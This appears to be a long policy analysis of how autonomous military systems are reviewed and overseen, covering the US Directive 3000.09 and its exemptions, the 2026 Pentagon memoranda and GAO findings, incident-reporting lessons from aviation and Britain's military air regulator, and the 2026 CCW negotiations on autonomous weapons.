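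Medical aircraft also need the enemy's agreement to search for the wounded in enemy territory or near the front line. An autonomous search drone would therefore lack the legal protection given to medical aircraft in many of the places where armed forces most want to use such drones. The aircraft that rescued the F-15E crew couldn't have claimed that protection either, because they were armed or flew as part of an attacking force.

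### What the American directive excludes

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) does not apply to unarmed platforms, to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, or to autonomous cyber capabilities. It also excludes mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. The directive therefore does not cover unarmed rescue drones, supply boats or surveillance gliders, however autonomous they are.

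The directive also covers weapon systems that use non-lethal force, including force that does no physical damage. A rescue drone with a jammer that attacked enemy radars on its own would probably count as an autonomous weapon. It could still avoid the special senior review, because the directive exempts non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment from that review.

The extent of legal review also depends on whether a system is a weapon. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memorandum that gives reviewers 10 days to finish legal reviews of counter-drone weapons once they have the information they need. Systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review. This is sensible for a microphone that warns soldiers of a drone, but less so for one that also supplies aiming data to an automatic gun.

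For AI outside the directive, the Pentagon has a 2021 memorandum with six principles for responsible AI, including monitoring after deployment. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 AI projects, including some for target identification and surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says four of the officials reported requirements that didn't align with the principles. Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to estimate how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage. The director of the audit also pointed out that the principles are only a memorandum, not a department instruction.

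### Weapons that attack and software that recommends

Target lists are the hardest case, because the software that produces them carries no weapon but can determine who is attacked. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare this decision-support software with autonomous weapons. They divide targeting into four phases: setting goals, developing targets and choosing how to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons act only in the third phase, while decision-support systems can influence several.

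| | Autonomous weapon | Decision-support system |
|---|---|---|
| How a wrong identification does harm | Directly, when the weapon attacks | Indirectly, when a person acts on it |
| Main legal worry | Whether users can foresee and control the effects | Whether users rely too much on the output |

The word "indirectly" could make recommendation software sound safer than it is. A drone wrongly trained to classify tractors as tanks stops making mistakes when it is destroyed or its mission ends, but if a decision-support system puts a school on a target list, the error can reach several units and persist for months. A person may catch it, but automation bias and lack of time can make that unlikely. Blanchard and Bruun accept that the two kinds of system can be hard to tell apart in practice.

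The study sets out three options for international talks on decision-support systems: add them to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or take no specific approach. According to the study, the similarities and differences between the two kinds of system could justify any of these, and the choice should reflect what states are willing to do. It compares them only in targeting, chosen as a high-risk use, and leaves out supply and maintenance. This is reasonable for a study of unintended harm from attacks, but it excludes incidents like the seizures at sea.

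### A new definition or a clearer one?

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of Directive 3000.09, due by early September, after which the Pentagon must review the directive every year. No updated text seems to be public.

CSIS wants the new definition to include software that selects targets and orders strikes by itself. But it then says the directive would cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which is much broader than its own definition. A surveillance drone that reports a tank could lead to a kill, as could a boat that delivers shells, although neither selects or engages a target.

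The definition is the better of the two proposals. It would cover software that orders a strike by itself, but not software that only gives advice. The broader proposal could overwhelm the reviewers. If even half of the Pentagon's roughly 300 AI projects needed senior approval both before development and before fielding, a few top officials would have to do about 300 reviews.

Tan argues for a smaller revision, because the directive doesn't make clear how narrowly an operator must define the group of targets that a semi-autonomous weapon may attack. In Tan's example, a brigade sends a swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones search for individual tanks nearby, they may attack some that were never in the formation. Tan also wants the Pentagon to say how it classifies software agents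 that plan and carry out several steps.

These proposals conflict less than they seem to. Tan accepts that autonomy may come to be spread across a network of connected systems instead of contained in a single weapon, which is the main reason CSIS wants a new definition. CSIS's definition would also need Tan's clarification about target groups, since software on a server could chase scattered tanks as easily as software on a drone.

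Settling this could become urgent if American practice changes. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, covers an unpublished targeting doctrine from April 2026 that describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official goes further, saying that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been in the loop. This is wrong, or at least misleading, because the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and sets out how officials can approve weapons that attack without further human input.

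### The same search software on two days

Software that searches drone video for people hiding in mountains could find an injured airman. The next day, a commander could use the same software to look for soldiers whose shoulder-fired missiles threaten the next rescue helicopter. Which reviews apply depends on what the software is connected to and who decides to attack.

| Use of the software | Status under the 2023 directive | Special senior review |
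|---|---|---|
| Monday: an unarmed drone finds the airman, and an officer sends rescuers | Outside the directive | No |
| Tuesday: the same drone finds a missile team, and an officer sends another aircraft to attack | Drone and software probably outside | No |
| Tuesday: an armed drone marks the team, and its operator decides whether to attack | Semi-autonomous weapon | No, but testing and legal review apply |
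| Tuesday: an armed drone attacks any missile team it recognises | Autonomous weapon | Yes, before development and before fielding |
| Tuesday: software on a server finds the team and orders a drone to attack, with nobody approving | Autonomous weapon on CSIS's reading | Yes, if that reading is right |

The second row shows the largest gap in the rules. Software that was used for rescue now helps to kill someone, but it may need no new review because the drone is still unarmed and an officer still decides. Neither CSIS's definition nor Tan's clarification of target groups would change this.

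A new test would be worthwhile because a setting that works well for rescue can be dangerous for attack. Suppose the drone films 10,000 people. Rescuers don't want to miss the airman, so they choose a setting that has a 99 percent chance of flagging him and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. They get about 100 false alarms, which they can check against his beacon.

On Tuesday there are 10 missile soldiers among the 10,000 people. If the accuracy is the same, the software flags about 10 of them and 100 others, so 91 percent of the people it flags are not missile soldiers. A stricter setting might find only six of the soldiers but wrongly flag one other person. That setting would be much better for choosing targets, but on Monday it would have missed the airman four times out of ten.

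Reviewing every rescue program as a weapon would delay machines that save lives. It would be better to require a new test when someone first wants to use a program's output to choose targets. Similarly, the directive already requires autonomous weapons that have passed senior review to be reviewed again if their missions or targets change substantially. But the new use may only involve sending the video to another recipient, with no change to the code. The switch could also happen within minutes during a rescue, and a commander with an injured airman won't wait for a review. Engineers would have to test the software for both uses beforehand and lock the targeting setting until it had passed.

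## Oversight within states: review, testing and incident records

When rescue software starts to choose targets, someone in the armed forces has to notice and have the authority to demand a new test. States mostly leave this to the commanders who are responsible for attacks, the lawyers who review weapons and the engineers who test them, all roles that existed before autonomous weapons.

### The case for the checks that already exist

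The law of war places duties on people, so a commander who orders an attack remains responsible for it even when software replaces the pilot. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". According to DoD ManTech, a US defence department site on manufacturing, every American weapon needs extensive testing and review, and Directive 3000.09 requires a further review for some autonomous weapons.

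Commanders also have selfish reasons to insist on reliable weapons, because a drone that confuses friend and foe may kill their own troops. Narrow systems are easier to test than general ones, since engineers know what each is for. A special regime for autonomous weapons would need to define autonomy, but there is no agreed definition, and developers could design their products to fall just outside whichever one was chosen. In an ordinary legal review, reviewers instead assess whether people can aim a weapon at lawful targets and limit its effects, regardless of the technology it uses.

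This is a strong argument for keeping the existing checks, but a weaker argument that they are sufficient. Testers had found that the Patriot system misclassified aircraft before the 2003 Iraq war, but the system still went into combat with the fault. It is also hard to hold a commander responsible for harm she could not have foreseen. If she relied on a test report she couldn't question, the error may lie somewhere among the programmers, the testers and whoever last changed the settings, and perhaps no single person did anything a court would punish.

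### Which weapons go to senior officials

Under the 2023 directive, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless it is exempt. The Department of Defense exempts supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships. It also exempts supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles and vessels, provided that they attack equipment and not people. A weapon that defends a crewed ship is exempt only if its purpose is to stop sudden or massed attacks, a condition that does not apply to weapons defending unmanned vessels.

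A navy could therefore mount a supervised automatic gun on its patrol boats to protect them from other boats, without asking the senior officials. If the rival did the same, the two boats could react to each other's moves like the patrol systems in the invented example, and neither weapon would have gone through this kind of review. The directive also relies on a separate dictionary to define "materiel", its word for equipment, so its own text doesn't make clear whether a crewed boat counts.

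The department's purchasing rules are supposed to make programmes document why a weapon is exempt. A working group from ten offices advises on this if a service asks. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces legislative text that would require the defence secretary to notify Congress of such waivers.

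It is hard to judge how strict the review is in practice. When the policy was about a decade old, Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of it, confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon outside the exemptions, or developers had kept their designs within them. Some may not have known how to begin. A specialist told Breaking Defense that it hadn't been clear whom to ask, and that the 2023 revision supplied the missing procedures. Since then the Pentagon has told DefenseScoop (2023) that it can't comment on the review of any particular weapon, so outsiders don't know whether officials have ever refused one.

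### What the officials check

Three officials must agree at each review. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the review before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the review before fielding. They must verify seven things at each review, and the two lists overlap as follows.

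| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows it | Trials and training have demonstrated it |
| Time and area | The weapon keeps to the limits its commander intends, or else stops or asks | No separate check |
| Risk to people and objects that are not targets | The design and planned use take account of it | No separate check |
| Failure and tampering | The design keeps both the likelihood and the consequences low | Safeguards are in place, and someone watches for changes in conditions, data and use |
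| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, and engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Operators | No separate check | They understand the controls, and their training covers the weapon's limits |
| The Pentagon's AI principles | Plans exist to follow them | Actual use will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the review |

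The directive's general testing rules partly fill the gaps in the last column. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon stays within its limits of time and area, and they must be stricter when a mistaken attack would do more harm.

This list is demanding, and a navy that followed it in good faith would catch many faults in a patrol drone, but it contains no numerical thresholds. The directive calls for "acceptable levels" of unintended engagement and assigns the research under secretary to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds. Without a threshold, three officials could approve the drone on a clean test record far too short to rule out dangerous failures.

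Expanding the fleet also doesn't trigger a new review of an approved weapon. New algorithms and new enemy countermeasures do, but a fleet can grow from 20 drones to 2,000 without one, even though that could multiply the number of incidents by a hundred. This is probably the easiest gap to close, since officials could approve a maximum number of total operating hours a year along with the design.

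Testers must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior". Such tests could show how a hundred copies of the same drone affect each other, but not how the drones would react to a rival's software, which the testers don't have.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The phrase does not require a person to approve each shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, points out that the policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has never had a clear definition.

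The vagueness lets officials demand more human judgement for a weapon that searches a town than for one that waits for torpedoes. A commander can exercise judgement when she approves a target, decides to launch, or sets the area and hours of operation. If she sends the patrol drone out for six hours in an area of 10 by 10 kilometres, she would probably satisfy the directive as long as she knew how the drone tends to fail and tests had confirmed that it stops at the edge of that area.

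An officer who approves an alert every five seconds is in the loop, but she probably does not exercise an appropriate level of judgement. The requirement for appropriate judgement also covers her weapon, but if she selects each target, the weapon is classed as semi-autonomous and never goes before the three senior officials for review.

Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Its use of "appropriate" is loose enough for officials to approve almost anything. They could show whether they do so by giving Congress a classified account of what they accepted as appropriate for each weapon and what they sent back.

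### The revision due in September

The update that the White House ordered in NSPM-11, its June 2026 memorandum, still doesn't seem to be public. The Pentagon may have missed the 90-day deadline, or it may have issued the revision without announcing it. According to NDTV, it approved its new targeting doctrine in April without a public announcement. The 2023 text remains the best public guide to the rules.

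The memorandum gives some idea of what the revision should contain. It criticizes earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and calls for faster adoption, but it also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it as needed. A person on the loop can do that, but a drone without a radio link would probably not meet the definition unless correcting its software after the mission is enough.

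The memorandum's section on accountability covers censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and privacy, but doesn't mention attacks on the wrong target. The memorandum also defines "AI incident response" to include technical malfunctions, but doesn't use the term in its orders. A classified annex, due at the same time as the revision, may use it.

Two other orders could help more. One gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. The other requires a plan for computing facilities, which is to include a range for testing national security systems if Congress provides the money. Common methods would let the three officials compare one drone's results with another's. The yearly review of the directive should help it keep up with the technology, though it also gives every administration a regular chance to loosen the rules.

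The April doctrine makes the revision more important. It says that fast wars may require "completely autonomous systems", and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but provides none. The directive would be the natural place for them.

### When delay counts as a risk

A memorandum of 28 September on counter-drone weapons puts pressure on officials not to delay or reject requests. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, reports that approval authorities must treat delay as an operational risk. According to ExecutiveGov, an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon-led body for counter-drone work. If an authority hasn't answered within 30 days, the requester notifies the defence secretary's office. If tests indicate a low or manageable risk, officials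 are to give interim approval and finish the paperwork later.

The memorandum mainly concerns bases and other sites in the United States. According to the St Kitts Nevis Observer, which reprinted the department's announcement, the memorandum does not change the rules on using such weapons or permit anyone to compromise public safety. It matters here because supervised weapons that defend bases are mostly exempt from the senior review, so ordinary safety and legal reviews are the main checks left.

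Delaying a weapon for review carries a risk that depends on where the weapon is needed. Suppose a base at home faces a 1 percent chance each month of a drone attack that would kill five people, and a new automatic gun would prevent it. A month-long review would then lead to 0.05 deaths on average. Suppose also that the gun has a 2 percent chance of a fault that would one day make it shoot down an aircraft with 100 people aboard, and that the review would find half of such faults. The review would then prevent one death on average (0.02 × 0.5 × 100), 20 times as many as the delay would cause. At a base abroad with a 30 percent chance of attack each month, the delay would cause 1.5 deaths on average, more than the review would prevent, so the commander should take the gun at once.

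According to ExecutiveGov's summary, the memorandum calls for commanders to make this kind of comparison, weighing the risk of waiting against the risk of using the weapon. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a corrected copy of 5 November requires officials to record every delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The memorandum does not seem to require a matching record when an official approves a weapon quickly and it later hits the wrong aircraft. This difference gives officials who are concerned about their careers a reason to favor approval. Officials could also record the predicted risk of every approval and compare it with what happened, which would take little extra work.

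Some recent rules require checks rather than remove them. Pentagon guidance in force since 8 September treats AI-written code as unverified and requires a person to approve AI-written changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers must also record the models and versions they used, which would help anyone investigating why a drone turned the wrong way.

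### Fewer testers, and ten projects out of 300

The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut funding for its operational test office by two-thirds. Under the directive, this office sets standards for the data that forces collect after fielding, approves the test plans of major programmes, and decides what further testing is needed when a system changes. Congress could restore the money, but if it doesn't, and each evaluation costs as much as before, the office could do about a third as many. Meanwhile, the department is preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command to field more autonomous systems.

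Exercises could take over some of the testing. The leaders of Project Agincourt promise in a letter quoted by MeriTalk that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". Soldiers find faults that engineers miss, but an exercise rarely lasts long enough to reveal a failure that happens once in 100,000 hours. The people who run exercises also often want the weapon, and an independent office is useful largely because it gains nothing if the weapon passes.

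According to KJZZ, six of the ten AI project officials surveyed by the Government Accountability Office, in results published on 14 October, reported that their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment. Looking for risks is part of the job, so this is not necessarily a bad sign, and the other four teams may not have looked. Most of the ten teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the Pentagon's AI principles.

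Three officials didn't know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment, which is more worrying. If the office picked its ten projects at random, three out of ten is compatible with a rate of 7 to 65 percent across all projects, or roughly 20 to 200 of the 300. If it picked them for some other reason, that range doesn't apply. A "don't know" is also less worrying from an engineer on an early prototype than from the manager of a system about to enter service. A short questionnaire to all 300 projects would show how common the problem is.

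The staffing figures don't depend on the sample. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten posts for the division that helps teach its staff about the principles. In February 2026 only three were filled, and according to the review the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. Three people dividing the 300 projects between them would have about two working days a year for each project, and ten would have about seven. Officials on the projects had asked for more access to this kind of expertise.

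The Pentagon agreed to address the understaffing and to clarify the duties of the office in charge. It had done neither by 22 October, but eight days is too short a time to conclude much from that.

### The Senate's draft

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would put the directive's review process into law, so a defence secretary could no longer abolish it unilaterally. The draft also largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

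It would also spell out what human judgement involves. Autonomous systems would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and have fail-safe mechanisms that give a person manual control. They would also have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The draft would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but it doesn't ban the use of AI in nuclear targeting.

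A strict reading of the supervision rule would exclude a drone that hunts without any link to shore. That is hard to reconcile with the committee's enthusiasm, so the rule more likely requires a design that permits supervision than constant supervision. The final wording would need to settle this, because otherwise a lawful weapon could become unlawful if jamming cut its link during a mission.

The record of target selection would preserve data that is usually lost when an attack drone destroys its logs on impact. To comply, a drone would have to transmit its last images and target score before it hits, or drop a recorder.

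The committee also wants a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Pentagon's existing practices suggest that it needs one. In a separate review of 13 AI purchases, GAO, the same congressional auditor, recommended that the defence department and three other agencies require their officials to collect lessons systematically, and all four agreed.

The committee's approval did not make these provisions law, and it is unclear which of them, if any, survive in the final bill. By mid-July the House and the Senate had different versions, which Field (2026) compares in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*. Field notes that the Senate version relies heavily on reporting requirements and limits officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Congress could use similar travel limits to get the repository built.

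### What aviation learned from near misses

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early, apparently because its crew misunderstood a clearance, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached other airlines.

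The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA has no power to punish pilots, and its analysts remove names and other identifying details. The FAA does not use the reports against pilots unless they concern an accident or a crime, and it normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. NASA now receives around 100,000 reports a year and issues warnings based on them.

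The chance of fixing a fault before it does harm depends heavily on the share of near misses that people report. Suppose a fault makes a fleet of drones try to attack the wrong boats, supervisors stop most of these attacks, and a single report is enough for engineers to fix the fault before it recurs. If supervisors stop a share *c* of the mistaken attacks and report a share *q* of those they stop, the chance that a report arrives before the first boat is hit is *cq*/(*cq* + 1 − *c*).

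| Near misses reported | If supervisors stop 95% of mistaken attacks | If they stop 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 33% |
| 1 in 10 | 66% | 9% |
| 1 in 50 | 28% | 2% |

When supervision is good, the force nearly always learns of the fault before anyone dies if operators report honestly, but usually doesn't if they are afraid to report. The right-hand column shows the risk with weapons that nobody watches closely. They produce few near misses to report, so a repository would help least with the most autonomous weapons.

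Unlike NASA's, a military repository would have to stay mostly secret, because its contents would be useful to an enemy. It would still have to reach every unit with the same software, or the military would repeat the mistake of 1974. Software could report some events automatically, such as a supervisor stopping an attack. But if commanders treated each stop as a lost target, operators would soon stop intervening, so even automatic reports would have to be kept from anyone who judges operators by the number of targets hit.

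Who keeps the records also matters. The counter-drone memorandum makes Task Force 401 the repository for hazard assessments of counter-drone weapons, and the task force is also responsible for tracking and eliminating delays in their use. Its staff may be scrupulous, but an operator with doubts about a gun would have to take them to the office responsible for speeding its use, a problem similar to the one pilots had with their regulator in 1975.

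Even a good incident repository wouldn't supply the missing data on hours of use. NASA's reports are voluntary, so their number may rise because danger has increased or because people are more willing to report.

### Britain's separate aviation regulator

Britain has done more to separate the people who check military aircraft from those who buy and fly them. In September 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave reviewed the accident and concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety assessment had been badly flawed, and that years of cuts and reorganisation had distracted the Ministry of Defence from safety. The ministry created the Military Aviation Authority the following year.

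The authority regulates the armed forces' aircraft, including uncrewed ones. Its rules make named senior officers, called duty holders, personally answerable for the risk to life from the aircraft they operate. This partly addresses the weakness in command responsibility, because a particular person has accepted the risk before an accident and a court doesn't have to search for one afterwards. Aircrew and engineers also have a confidential reporting scheme. The American services do something similar in their safety investigations, where they promise witnesses that nobody will use their statements to punish them.

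Britain's policy on weapons that choose their own targets calls for "context-appropriate human involvement", which is no clearer than the American phrase. Britain must review the legality of new weapons because it is a party to the First Additional Protocol, while the United States does so under its own policy. The authority belongs to the same ministry as the forces it regulates, so a determined minister could weaken it.

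The aviation regulator mainly checks whether aircraft are safe to fly. A patrol drone could fly for years without crashing and still mistake fishing boats for gunboats, and an uncrewed boat with the same recognition software would be outside the regulator's remit. Britain could extend the model by making a duty holder answerable for mistaken attacks as well as crashes, in the air and at sea, and by taking confidential reports of both.

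## Oversight between states: binding limits or ways to manage incidents

A regulator can order tests of its own country's naval drones but not of a neighbour's. About 100 governments want to fill this gap with a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. Russia argues that existing law is enough, and the United States prefers voluntary guidelines. Some researchers and former officials want rivals to agree on practical measures, such as hotlines and rules for close encounters, with or without a treaty.

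A hypothetical incident can test all of these ideas. An armed drone with no link to shore patrols a disputed sea boundary. It mistakes a trawler's mast for a gun and sinks the boat, killing its crew of four. The neighbouring state's navy puts to sea.

### The case for a treaty

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants states to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* describes them as weapons whose effects nobody can adequately foresee or control, and weapons designed or used to attack people directly. The position the ICRC published in 2021 would restrict other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, for a limited time and in a limited area, away from civilians, and with a person able to intervene. The ICRC wants states to negotiate binding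 rules of this kind in 2027.

If both states had joined such a treaty and obeyed it, the drone would probably not have been hunting alone in waters full of fishing boats. Most of that protection would come from the treaty's restrictions. Its ban on attacking people might not cover a drone that hunts naval boats, because boats are objects, although all of these have sailors aboard.

Supporters of binding limits argue that rules are easiest to agree on before armed forces depend on a weapon. States banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had fielded them in numbers. Autonomous weapons are also fairly cheap, so they could spread quickly. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International urges states to start negotiating before these systems become entrenched in military practice.

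It may already be late for that. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) cites New York Times reporting on civilian deaths linked to autonomous weapons in Ukraine. But activists quoted in *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (Africanews, 2026) say that drones that strike independently have so far appeared only in select instances.

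The main weakness of a treaty is that the states with the most drones could stay out. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither the 1997 treaty against landmines nor the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions. Members can also leave, as some European states recently left the landmine treaty over Russian threats (Al-Monitor, 2026). A drone treaty might likewise lose members during a crisis, when their drones would be more dangerous.

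### The case for existing law and voluntary norms

The law of war already requires commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians, to avoid excessive civilian harm and to take precautions, whatever weapon they use. According to The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН*, Russia argues that this law covers autonomous weapons. A new treaty might bind only careful states, and its definitions could be out of date before it entered into force. Voluntary guidelines are quicker to write and change, and might reach armed forces that would never accept a binding treaty.

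In 2023, the United States introduced the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It commits governments to testing, legal review and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not.

Support for another set of voluntary norms has shrunk. The first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague in 2023, produced a call to action that both the United States and China endorsed. China did not endorse the text from the second summit, in Seoul in 2024. Reuters reported that only 35 of 85 countries signed at the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, and that neither the United States nor China did. Voluntary norms are attractive mainly because powerful states might accept them, so this is a serious setback.

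Russia also has its own reasons to resist new rules. It seems to be developing more autonomous drones during the war it is fighting, so it would be among the first states affected by any restriction.

Existing law would not help much with the trawler. The law of war applies in armed conflict, and lawyers could dispute whether a single mistaken shot starts one. Even if the law applies, an honest mistake after reasonable precautions may not break it. The owner could still pay compensation, but it can come too late to make a fleet turn round. The United States paid the families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655 only in 1996, eight years after shooting down the plane, and did not admit legal liability.

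### What 163 states voted for

The CCW is a framework to which states add protocols, each on one kind of weapon. It has five, the latest from 2003. In 2023, members asked an expert group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike.

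Governments then offered competing plans for the next step. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a protocol within a year. The United States proposed a five-year process. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, suggested a compromise.

| Plan | Time for the work | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Seven states | 25 days of talks in 2027 | Draft protocol in 2027 |
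| Schialer | 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 | Draft protocol by 2028 |
| United States | Five years | Non-binding instrument |
| Conference decision of 21 November | Two years | An instrument whose legal force is undecided |

On 29 October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, voted on a resolution about these talks. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports 163 votes in favour, five against and nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained.

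The 163 states that voted for the resolution may not all want a binding treaty, because it urges the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", and an instrument can be voluntary. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* puts support for binding rules at 98 states halfway through the November conference. The two totals also come from different groups of states, since the UN has 193 members and the CCW has only 128 parties.

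China's position is especially unclear. A French researcher told Excélsior that China favours a binding instrument once "conditions have matured", which she considers a calculated ambiguity. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report, lists China among the states that expressed support for, or openness to, a new protocol in Geneva, three weeks after China abstained in New York.

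### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November. It takes decisions by consensus, so a single objection can block a text. If each of the 128 parties had a 99 percent chance of accepting a text, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would accept it would be 28 percent (0.99¹²⁸). Real objections are less random, but the calculation shows why drafters keep removing anything that might lead another state to object.

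Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. It wanted to limit the participation of the European Union and non-governmental organisations, and accused the EU of politicising the talks. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report, says Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the draft text changed over the last two days of negotiations. Early in the week, a clear majority had backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, its main provisions were all in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand. Overnight it became an instrument with both binding and non-binding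 elements. At about two in the morning on Saturday, the draft still required states to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By 3.30 the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed, and states were to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus.

Løvold works for Lex International, a group that favours a treaty, and blames both Russia and the United States. Diplomats who spoke to the Guardian accused Russia of deliberate delay but said the American delegation had looked for a text that everyone could accept. The United States had still opposed binding rules, so it got much of what it wanted without having to block the conference itself.

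The result settles less than either side's reaction suggests. According to Anews, a Turkish news site, the expert group can recommend what legal force the instrument should have, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, told reporters the talks would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under the law of war and which they can only regulate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible. But either Russia or the United States can block one in 2028 as easily as in 2026.

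Treaty supporters could try to get round the veto. Stop Killer Robots (2026) points to Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of parties, 65 or more, can have the UN secretary-general convene a negotiating conference open to all states. If all 98 supporters of binding rules agreed, they would have enough votes. But the article also requires states to adopt a new protocol in the same manner as the convention, which they adopted by consensus in 1980. Opponents could use this to demand a veto at the new conference too.

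States could also negotiate outside the CCW, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch argues that they can agree on a treaty in 15 months. They could probably write one that quickly, but dropping the consensus rule would not bring in the states that object. In the Geneva talks, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement, so the reluctance goes well beyond Russia and the United States.

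### What the American and Soviet navies agreed in 1972

Rivals can reduce the danger of incidents without giving up any weapons. In May 1967 the American destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. Crews regularly cut across each other's bows and aimed guns at each other. On 25 May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set these rules:

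- Ships that watch the other side's ships must stay far enough away to avoid a risk of collision.
- Crews must not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships.
- Pilots must take great care when they approach the other side's ships and aircraft, and must not simulate attacks on ships.
- Ships must use agreed signals to announce what they are about to do.
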